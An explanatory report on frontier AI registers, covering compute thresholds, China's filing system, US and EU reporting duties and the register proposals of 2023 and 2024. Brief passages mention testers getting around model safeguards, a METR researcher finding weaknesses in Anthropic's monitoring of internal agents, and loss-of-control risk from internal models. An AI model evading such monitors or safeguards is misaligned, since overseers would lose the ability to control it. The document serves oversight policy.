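# National AI safety authorities that register frontier AI systems: proposals, powers and cooperation across borders

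## What it means to register a frontier AI system

Registering a frontier AI system means filing specified information about an advanced AI model, or about the company that builds it, with a public authority. The law requires the filing, but a company that has filed can carry on without the authority's approval. Governments keep similar registers in many other fields. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps lists of food facilities, drugs and medical devices, and the European Chemicals Agency registers substances that firms make or import in amounts above one tonne a year. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) based its proposal for national databases of frontier AI models on such registers. It argued that without such databases, governments had to rely on whatever developers chose to share.

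An AI model is a large collection of numbers called parameters. During training, computers feed the model text and other data in small units called tokens (for text, words or pieces of words) and adjust the parameters until the model's predictions improve. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its day, able to do varied tasks such as writing software and answering scientific questions. This definition doesn't work in a statute because nobody can measure a model's capability before it exists. Lawmakers have therefore mostly used a cruder measure, the amount of computation that goes into training.

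### Models that never leave the building

A register of frontier AI systems is most useful to governments for learning about models that companies use only internally. It is less needed for models on sale, because their makers advertise them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the ways outsiders learn about a released model whether or not its maker cooperates: users report faults, researchers analyse it, journalists write about it and competitors scrutinise it. None of this happens with a model that only the company's own staff use, so without a register officials cannot reliably find out that it exists or what it can do.

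Companies often let staff use versions of their models that comply with any request, including those the public versions refuse. They may also give internal systems access to company code and the ability to start new training runs. By early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. Kwon and Casper argue that the dangers lawmakers name, such as loss of human control, are most likely to appear when models are used inside companies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal AI systems, gives only a speculative description of them because outsiders have too little insight into them.

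Without a duty to file, an authority may never learn that a system exists, and so may not know to demand documents about it. Kwon and Casper found this flaw in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that members of the US Congress introduced in 2025. Officials could request code, data and trained parameters, but would first have to know which companies to ask. In nuclear power, by contrast, federal inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and a drug company must send the FDA its trial protocols before testing begins. An AI system can be stored as a file, which is far easier to hide than a reactor. This difference makes the nuclear comparison imperfect but, if anything, strengthens the case for a filing duty.

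It is less clear what the filing should contain. California's law already requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues found in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that neither that law nor the EU's code of practice specifies what a company should disclose about the internal models. They propose that companies report which tasks the models do, how long they run without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies reasonably worry that such details can reveal their research strategy to competitors. Charnock and colleagues would send the sensitive part to regulators in confidence and publish a summary, though they admit that the regulator might still dislike what it reads. In October 2026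 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that US firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026).

### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. People often confuse this total with computing speed because the two have similar abbreviations (FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS). A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, while California and New York set theirs at 10^26 and also apply a revenue test.

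*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives four reasons for using training compute as the measure. More compute has tended to bring more capability. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. Outsiders, such as the data centre's owner, can potentially check it without seeing trade secrets. Finally, because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small firms.

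For an ordinary language model, one multiplication gives a fair estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, contains the derivation. Producing a prediction takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to correct the parameters takes about four more. The count excludes attention, a component that typically used less than 10% of the compute in models of that period.

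Training a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13) takes about 4.8 × 10^25 operations, which is six times the product of the two numbers. That is nearly five times the EU threshold and a little under half the American threshold of 10^26. The developer would have to notify the European Commission if it meant to sell the model in the EU, but the model would not by itself bring the company under the California or New York law. With the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

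A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, each chip's top speed, and the fraction of that speed it actually reaches. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. For example, 20,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of it, would need about 69 days to train the model above. The Commission asks for accuracy within 30%. An error of that size makes no difference for a model at 4.8 × 10^25 operations, but it could determine whether a model at 9 × 10^24 is counted as above the 10^25 threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two methods as one check on a developer's declared figure.

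Outsiders' estimates of training compute are a poor substitute for figures that developers declare. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations, from xAI and OpenAI, and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded that California's law would in practice reach just those two companies. But *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, also names Google and Anthropic among the developers that Californian and EU rules govern. The most likely explanation is that the public count is incomplete, since only the developers have the real figures.

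### What the estimate leaves out

Multiplying by six assumes that every parameter helps process every token. Many developers now use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the model. The formula still works for these models if one counts only the parameters active for each token, as the tests in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) confirm. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion for each token, its training compute would fall to 4.8 × 10^24 operations, below the EU threshold, though its advertised size would stay the same.

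Later stages of training add to the total. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many trial answers and the training process rewards the good ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the computation used to generate those answers and check them against a reference copy of the model, as well as the usual computation for adjusting the parameters. By the arithmetic above, that comes to roughly ten operations per parameter per token instead of six.

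The Commission's guidelines count much of this extra work. A developer that generates 100 private training samples and keeps ten must count the computation used to generate all 100. It does not have to count failed experiments, safety tests, or the training of a larger "parent" model whose output is used to train a smaller one. A small model can therefore gain some of a large model's ability while its own total stays below the threshold.

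If the original developer keeps training a model after release, the European Commission treats every descendant of the same main training run as one model. Another company that modifies the model takes on the developer's duties only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the example above, a third is 1.6 × 10^25 operations, so a second company could use more compute than the EU threshold to modify the model and still not meet the test.

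The largest omission is the computing power a model uses when it runs. A developer can get better results from a finished model without further training by letting it reason longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that uses repeated attempts and longer reasoning. Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), thought this might make regulation by threshold unworkable, although he acknowledged that an older model could not make good use of unlimited running time. One remedy is to count all compute, including what a model uses in operation. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers making cloud companies track it, which would be more intrusive because someone would have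 to learn what customers were using the computers for.

Erben and colleagues accept that the link between training compute and capability has weakened, but they find no better measure available before release. They would use compute to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models for closer scrutiny. Ansari would also keep the compute threshold as a first screen. This seems sensible, since an authority can use the threshold to choose which models to examine but can infer little from it about how dangerous they are. The threshold is not always public. A US executive order of June 2026 gives the government a voluntary early look at "covered models", which are identified using a classified threshold, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains.

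### From filing to forbidding

Registration is the mildest of six powers that a state might hold over frontier developers. They run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Power | How it works | What the authority learns | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A developer files set information and keeps it current | Who the developers are, or which models exist | Nothing, though it may fine those who fail to file |
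| Notification | A developer reports that a particular model has met, or will meet, a legal condition | That this model exists, sometimes before training ends | Nothing by itself |
| Incident reporting | A developer reports events on a legal list, such as theft of a model or loss of control over it | What has gone wrong | Nothing by itself, though a report may prompt an order |
| Audit | An outsider examines models, records or safeguards | Whether the developer's account is accurate | Nothing, unless the law attaches a consequence to a bad result |
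| Licensing | An activity is unlawful until the authority approves it | Whatever the authority demands before approval | Training, release or use, before it begins |
| Emergency order | The authority tells a developer to restrict, change or withdraw a model | Little that is new | A model already in use |

The reporting duties apply at different times. An EU developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate, before a large training run starts, whether the model will pass, so officials can hear of a model well before the public does. An incident report comes after the event, and only if the developer notices it. In California, the developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it.

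All these filings rely on what developers report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that under California's law the state trusts companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence because they hold much of the expertise, while public bodies gain the means to check that evidence. Kwon and Casper, however, found no independent mechanism for checking in the same law. An audit can provide one. Charnock and colleagues cite a researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Legislators remain divided over whether to require audits. According to CSIS, Illinois made them compulsory after New York and California had dropped the idea from their bills.

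Licensing requires much more of the state than registration, because a licensing body must judge whether a model is safe enough, while a registrar needs to check that a form is complete. McKernon and colleagues observe that current research cannot identify every risk. They left licensing out of their register, mainly to limit the burden on developers. In 2023, however, OpenAI publicly advocated licences for powerful models.

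A government can restrict a frontier model by emergency order without having licensed or registered it. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and Anthropic suspended both for all users, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The request achieved part of what an order would have. But officials could act in both cases because they knew the models existed, and they could not have done so with a model known only to its developer.

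Even a filing that contains little information matters when the authority receiving it holds several of these powers. Once notified of a model, the European Commission can demand information, run its own tests on the model, require changes or a recall, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Companies, models and the bodies that keep watch

New York's law registers developers, whereas McKernon and colleagues wanted a register of models, and each EU notification concerns a single model. Listing companies is easier because a company has a legal identity and an agent who can receive court papers, and it does not change from week to week. But as Kwon and Casper point out about New York, a list of companies does not show which systems those companies run internally.

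Listing models fills that gap, but it requires deciding where one model ends and the next begins. Developers can retrain internal systems continuously, with no release date to mark a new version. Product names don't settle the question either, because under the Commission's rule about descendants of one training run, a "new" release may legally be the old model. Even a law about models can miss some that are used internally. The Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market at least where that use is essential to a product or service for others in the EU, or affects people's rights there. Models used solely for scientific research and development fall outside the Act. It is unclear whether the Act covers a model used only to help its developer build the next one.

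It also matters who receives the information. An AI safety authority is a public body with legal powers over developers, such as the power to receive filings, demand information or order changes. One example is the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. An AI safety institute tests models and does research, usually by agreement with developers and without power to compel them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute works in the same way.

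An institute that tests models may well understand them better than an authority that only reads forms. Testers from CAISI and the British institute have found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, which the companies then strengthened. But their access depends on the companies' consent. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to give the British institute its Mythos 5.1 model before release, although it had granted access to similar American organisations, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute, which had no legal power to require access, would not get to test new models from either company.

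## 2021 to 2023: the first filing rules and the first calls for a national register

China set up one of the earliest filing systems for AI, largely to control what people read and watch online. On 31 December 2021, four agencies issued rules on recommendation algorithms, the programs that decide which posts, videos or search results a user sees. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, coordinates enforcement. According to DigiChina's English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The rules define neither phrase and set no threshold for the algorithm's size or computing power.

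A provider must file within ten working days of launching its service. It gives its name, the form of the service, the field of use and the type of algorithm, attaches a self-assessment, and proposes the text that the public will see. If the papers are complete, officials have 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the company must display on its website or app. Officials can warn a provider that fails to file. If it refuses to correct the failure, they can suspend its updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, a small sum for a large internet company.

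The CAC released the first thirty entries in August 2022, and they contained very little. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) describes most of them as a single page with six short answers. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network, explained that the algorithm adds up how much people search for, discuss and share a topic, then multiplies the total by an interaction rate.

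Companies tell the regulator more in private than in public. Sheehan and Du worked out from the filing website's user manual that companies must name every dataset they trained on and its source, declare any use of biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. Companies do not appear to hand over code, and it is unclear whether officials could have made much use of it. At one meeting with the CAC, staff of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, resorted to metaphors and simplified language. Sheehan and Du still thought the register worthwhile, because the CAC could use it to find gaps in its knowledge and as a basis for demanding more information.

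### A filing that works as a gate

In late 2022 new CAC rules extended the filing duty to "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. The rules cover companies that supply the technology as well as those that run services that use it, so Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and once for its business products.

In April 2023 the CAC turned next to generative AI and published a draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, which would have required companies to submit a security assessment before offering a product to the public. The final version, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect that August and dropped that timing requirement. It requires a security assessment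 and a filing under the older rules, which allow a company to launch first and file afterwards.

Officials applied the rules more strictly than the text required. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous analysis by Bit Wise based on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024, describes two parallel filings. The original algorithm filing had become largely a formality. For generative products aimed at the public, officials also required what lawyers call a large model filing. The developer submits a self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also opens test accounts so that officials, or possibly contractors, can try the model before release. If they dislike the model's answers, the developer adjusts it and they test it again. One lawyer said that it isn't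 really possible to fail, but that a company can be stuck in this loop for a long time.

Specialists disagree about whether this is registration or licensing. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many firms merely register their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan concluded that officials were treating the process more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's evidence supports Sheehan's conclusion, at least for chatbots and image generators. A company that cannot launch until an official is satisfied in effect needs a licence. The filing time also suggests licensing. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported that officials in Beijing had announced the cut to two months in February 2026. That is still longer than the 30 working days the 2021 rules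 allow for checking that papers are complete.

Bit Wise's sources agreed that the tests focus on content. The measures require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbid output that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. The CAC has not said what else it tests for, so outsiders cannot tell how well the tests would detect other dangers, such as a model that could help someone build a weapon.

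The number of filings has grown quickly. The CAC put the total at 190 models in August 2024, as Bit Wise reports. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the process, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the latest notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Apps that simply call a filed model go through a lighter registration with a local office, and 955 had done so. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 filed services and 435 registered apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC therefore accepted 497 new services in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 it accepted in all of 2025.

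Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* gives a much larger figure of 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies by April 2025. It relies on a spreadsheet that the research firm Trivium China compiled from the CAC's records of algorithm filings and described in *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. The 3,739 are therefore entries under the older, easier procedure and cannot be compared with the 1,245.

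Both lists include products of every size, so neither is a register of frontier models. The Beijing Cyberspace Administration's July 2026 notice, *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), includes Apple Intelligence among seven newly filed services that run on phones. More importantly, the 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory could train a model far ahead of anything on sale and, as long as only its own staff used it, would not have to file it with the CAC under these measures. The strictest filing system in any country therefore does not cover internal models, which are the hardest for outsiders to detect.

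### The July 2023 proposal for a national register

In the week that China adopted its generative AI measures, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) called for a different kind of register in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They wanted governments to know who was training the most powerful models, and pointed out that even the companies building them could only guess what their competitors were doing. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar then at the University of Toronto, had advised OpenAI since 2018. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, then headed the Carnegie Endowment, and Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publisher.

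The proposal was to register models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, with governments defining the threshold by size and capabilities. Developers of models above the threshold would have to tell the government, in confidence, each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The draft EU law of the time called instead for a public database. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the register.

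Developers would keep the models themselves and the data files used to train them. Hadfield and colleagues wanted to protect intellectual property, and they worried about hackers breaking into the register. If the register holds only descriptions, an intruder may learn how a company trained its model but would not get a working copy. The drawback is that officials would have no copy of the model to test.

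Enforcement would rest mainly on a ban on deploying unregistered models above the threshold or using their services. The ban would bind customers as well as developers, so a bank buying access to a model could ask for proof of registration. A developer that filed inadequate or deceptive information would face penalties including, at a minimum, removal of the model from the register, after which nobody could lawfully use it.

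Hadfield and colleagues expected most developers to comply, which would leave officials free to scrutinize the few that did not. This works only if someone notices the evasion. Customers are well placed to notice when a company sells an unregistered model, because they can ask for proof of registration. A company that uses a model only internally would also have to register it, but no customers would be there to ask for proof.

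### Licences and red lines

Hadfield and colleagues treated licensing as something governments might add later for particular uses, such as models that help run a power grid. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, took licensing more seriously. Its many contributors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

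Anderljung and colleagues started from three difficulties. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a deployed model. Capabilities also spread, because others can steal a model, copy it or download it if the developer publishes it. If a model can't be recalled, a rule that applies only after something has gone wrong comes too late. They therefore called for safety standards, for registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and for some way to make developers comply with the standards.

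Registration supplies only information. To secure compliance, the paper considered giving a supervisory authority the power to penalise developers after a breach. It also suggested that governments might require a licence in advance for the wide deployment of a frontier model, and possibly for its development. It cited aviation, drug manufacture and banking as industries in which states already require licences. The paper recognised the risk that established companies would shape the rules to keep rivals out. Readers could fairly apply that warning to the paper itself, because some of its contributors worked for such companies.

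The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Its October 2023 statement, which followed a meeting near Oxford, went further still. IDAIS (2023) recommended mandatory registration for creating, selling or using any model above a certain level of capability, "including open-source copies and derivatives". It also recommended that governments monitor large data centres, track incidents and require independent audits.

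The participants wanted agreed red lines and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, including every copy. This helps explain why they wanted copies registered, since nobody can shut down a copy without knowing where it is. They also wanted developers of the most advanced models to convince regulators, during training and again before deployment, that their systems would not cross the lines. This amounts to licensing, although the word does not appear in the statement.

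The IDAIS scheme is most ambitious and hardest to carry out in its treatment of copies and derivatives. Anyone can download the parameters of an open model. Once thousands of people have done so, a registrar must either find them all or rely on them to come forward, and those planning to misuse the model have the least reason to. Leaving copies out would also be a problem, because a dangerous model is no safer after someone downloads and renames it. The statement does not explain how a registrar would keep track of copies, or how a developer setting out to create a model could tell whether it will exceed a capability threshold.

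### Executive Order 14110

The United States adopted a reporting duty that same month without passing a new law. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order directed the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health.

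Until Commerce wrote a more precise technical definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The general threshold was meant for models that did not yet exist. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the threshold was roughly five times the level at which Hadfield and colleagues would have started.

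Companies had to report three kinds of information:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process from attack;
- who owned and held the finished model's parameters, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or do something dangerous, and what the company had done in response.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations a second in a single data centre with fast internal connections. A cluster at that threshold would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or 29 days at a more realistic 40% of full speed. Commerce could therefore learn of a cluster that could train a reportable model in about a month,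 and could question the owner if they reported no such training.

This duty began when a company planned to train a model, so it covered models that the company meant to keep for itself, which China's filing rules missed. But the order gave Commerce no power to approve or block a model based on the information it received.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have turned the duty into a regular quarterly survey. It had not finished the rule when Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked the order the same day. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation. Hadfield and colleagues had suggested that registration might begin under existing federal law. They were right, but a president can revoke a duty that an earlier president created by executive order. California and New York later put the figure of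 10^26 into statutes, which are harder to undo.

### Whether a register would achieve anything

Cuéllar also co-wrote a long critique of proposals like his own. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford, examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. It assessed whether each measure would reduce the harm it was aimed at, whether the technology existed to comply with it, and whether a government agency could run it.

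In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that students without scientific training had used chatbots for an hour and obtained leads on how to cause a pandemic. Such reports contributed to calls for registration and licences. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. They also cite a smaller system, not a language model, that generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours on its developers' own server. They suggest that if the danger lies in making a pathogen, controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials may do more good than controls on models.

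The Wikipedia comparison concerns the models of 2023, so it cannot show what later models add. The example of the smaller system is harder to answer, because any register with a high size threshold will miss it. The executive order partly addressed this problem with a lower threshold for biological models, but that threshold also measured computing power rather than danger.

Proponents reply that they never expected a register to prevent an attack by itself. Hadfield and colleagues note that existing laws prohibit many of the worst uses of AI, and that registration would help officials enforce them. McKernon and colleagues, who developed the idea in a 2024 proposal with help from Cuéllar and O'Reilly, add that governments could use a register to decide which kinds of model need further rules. This is a fair answer, but it means the benefit depends on what officials do with the entries.

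Guha and colleagues also expect trouble with the volume of filings, with evasion, and with coordination between agencies. Some evidence on volume comes from China, where a lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting thorough checks to high-risk models. But the CAC tests products of every size, several times if necessary. An American or European office that only collected written descriptions of perhaps twenty very large models would have far less to do. On coordination, Chinese lawyers complained that overlapping "security assessment" systems confused companies, even though one agency handled the filings. Hadfield and colleagues had named three possible American homes for a register without choosing among them.

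The objections to licensing are stronger. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the same research, warns that a licensing scheme would need a dedicated agency and clear standards for testing models before release, which could take years to establish. Licensing could also burden smaller developers most and concentrate the market in a few rich companies. The brief extends many of these concerns to registration, but they matter less there if the threshold is high and the form short, since a company with the money to train a frontier model can cover the cost of filing.

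Proponents have a weaker answer to the warning that registration may undermine independent evaluation, even as it narrows the gap between what companies and governments know. Under the ban on using unregistered models, an academic who wanted to study one above the threshold, perhaps because its developer had evaded the law, would break the law by running it. Hadfield and colleagues included no exception for research. A legislature could easily write one, but it would then have to decide who counts as a researcher.

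## 2024: what a register of models would hold and how it would be enforced

The 2023 proposal for a national register listed only a few facts that developers should file. In 2024 Gillian Hadfield, who had co-written it, worked with Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser and Deric Cheng on a full form and a plan for enforcing the register. Under their proposal, developers would mostly report things they already knew, officials would ask only for facts with a clear use, and nobody would need permission to release a model.

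### Which models qualify, and when

A developer would have to register a model that meets any one of four tests:

- it took at least 10^26 operations to train;
- it learned from at least 10^14 tokens;
- it uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time when running;
- it took at least 10^23 operations, and either its training data came mainly from a high-risk field or someone has shown that it makes dangerous work in such a field easier.

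The high-risk fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy or improve itself without help. McKernon and colleagues set the figures just above those of models released before January 2024, so that developers would not have to file for older models.

The second and third tests cover models that the first would miss. A model trained on 10^14 tokens needs about 167 billion active parameters to reach 10^26 operations, so a smaller model trained on that much data would qualify by its data alone. A model with a trillion active parameters would qualify by its size even if its developer trained it on fewer than 17 trillion tokens.

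The fourth test sets a much lower threshold, 10^23, which President Biden's executive order had applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences. McKernon and colleagues extend it to other fields, which partly answers the complaint that a high threshold misses small, specialised systems. But the wording is loose. Many general models that write good software could help a novice attack a computer network, and a strict official might require all of them to be registered.

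The developer would file before first giving the public access to the model. Other industries often register earlier. A drug company applies to the FDA before clinical trials, and a pesticide maker registers before manufacture. McKernon and colleagues chose the later point because a developer cannot report final test results or total compute during training, and because many models never reach the public. They accepted that a model can do harm before release, for instance if someone steals it, and wanted governments to look into the development stage eventually. On this point the 2024 design is weaker than the 2023 proposal and the executive order, which both covered models that a company kept for itself, because a developer could use a model internally for years without filing anything.

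Developers also release many variants of one model, and a full form for each would fill the register with near-duplicates. The FDA lets drug makers register different strengths of the same medicine together. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer register a "family" of models and describe only the most capable in detail. A later version would need a new form if it exceeded the family's most capable model by about 20% in size, data or compute, or in its score on a test of a dangerous ability. It would also need one if the developer released it more than two or three years after first registering the family (McKernon and colleagues give both figures). Otherwise the developer would only have to add its name. Because companies would be tempted to put everything into one family, every member would have to meet the strictest rule that applied to any of them.

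### The form

| Group | What the developer files | Why officials would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Company's legal name, address, business number and emergency contact; each model's name, release date and market status | To reach the responsible company quickly and take legal action if necessary |
| Openness | The licence, and whether users can obtain the parameters, training data or code | Nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded |
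| Size | Total parameters and average active parameters, with the total accurate to 10% | Larger models tend to be more capable |
| Training compute | Operations used in all stages of training, accurate to 10% | More compute also tends to bring more capability |
| Training data | Number of tokens, accurate to 5%, and types of data, such as video or genetic data | Specialised data can point to specialised dangers |
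| Architecture | The general design, the number and types of layers (the stages through which data passes), and any major innovations | A better design can achieve more with the same size and compute |
| Hardware | Total speed of the computers that train and run the model, and the name of any cloud provider | To gauge a developer's capacity without learning where its machines are |
| Security | Measures that protect the parameters, private training data and source code | Criminals and rival states have reason to steal them |
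| Evaluations | Methods and results of the tests the developer has run, including successful attacks on safeguards | To learn what the developer knows about the risks |
| Uses | A few plain sentences on the model's purpose, and any major alternative uses found | To aim later rules at high-risk uses |
| Monitoring | What the developer watches for after release, and what would make it act | Some faults appear only when many people use a model |

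The entries for size, data and compute can be checked against each other. An official could multiply active parameters by tokens and then by six, and ask for an explanation if the result was far from the declared compute. The permitted error for compute is 10%, much smaller than the 30% the European Commission later accepted.

McKernon and colleagues left out some facts that officials might well want. Their summary lists the origin of the training data, but the detailed design does not require it, because developers regard their sources as a commercial advantage and fear lawsuits over them. China's regulator does make companies name every dataset. The form also omits the location of data centres, which saboteurs could use. McKernon and colleagues give two examples to show that governments do not always keep secrets or guard buildings well. In 2015, 22.1 million records were stolen from the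 US government's personnel office, and in another case a nun and two pacifists got into a site holding 100 tons of enriched uranium.

Officials could learn the most from the evaluations entry, but it is the least dependable. The design does not prescribe any tests, because none could yet show that a frontier model was safe, so a developer need only report those it has chosen to run. A company that tests thoroughly may therefore appear more dangerous in the register than one that hardly tests at all.

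Almost everything on the form would be confidential, open only to approved officials. The public could search for a model and learn only whether its developer had registered it. Similarly, the FDA publishes basic facts about approved drugs but protects proprietary trial data, and the EU's chemicals agency publishes how a substance is classified but not its full composition. McKernon and colleagues also want government staff to run the register themselves, partly so that officials learn about AI by doing so. They argue that outsourcing judgement contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, when investors relied on private credit ratings, and to recent failures at Boeing, which certified some of its own work.

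### Making customers check

As in the 2023 proposal, McKernon and colleagues would leave most of the enforcement to customers. Anyone using a model above the thresholds would have to check that it was registered, and could be fined for not doing so. Similarly, banks must verify who their clients are, and American pharmacies must check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription for a controlled drug.

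The authority would give each model an identifying number and its developer a digital certificate and a logo to display. The customers' duty might begin six to twelve months after the register opened, giving them time to learn the rules. Fines for large organisations could reach a substantial share of turnover. Developers that failed to register would also be fined, either by the day or as a share of turnover, but McKernon and colleagues expect lost sales to matter more. The method also needs fewer inspectors. McKernon and colleagues would target companies that build models into phones, search engines and other products, and see little point in prosecuting individuals who chat with an unregistered model.

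Only the developer knows whether a model exceeds the thresholds, so a customer who doesn't find a model in the register cannot tell whether the developer has broken the law or made a smaller model. McKernon and colleagues expect large clients to demand a written guarantee that the model is either registered or exempt. That should work between companies with lawyers, but a small business may have to take the developer's word.

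The method cannot cover internal models because they have no customers. It is also weaker for open models. The rule still applies to a business that downloads one, and a large firm would probably obey it. But people can alter and rename a copy, and a certificate for the original doesn't show what is running on someone else's computer.

Enforcement would only partly work for models hosted abroad. A government can punish its own companies for using an unregistered foreign service even when it cannot collect a fine from the developer. But a foreign firm could use the model to write software and sell it in the country that had banned the model. The buyers would not have used the model themselves and would have nothing to check. Individuals could also use the service directly, and the authority does not intend to pursue them.

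### Sharing reports with rivals and outside experts

A confidential register does little to help developers learn from one another's mistakes. A few months earlier, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) had proposed sharing reports with a wider group. Hadfield was again a contributor, and some of the others worked at Google DeepMind. The scheme could rely on voluntary commitments or be written into law.

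Only governments would receive the commercially sensitive facts, including the models' design, data, compute and training goals, how people use them, and how the company expects them to be used. The scheme covers current and upcoming training runs, so officials could learn of a model before its training began, whereas the register requires a filing only when the developer is about to release the model.

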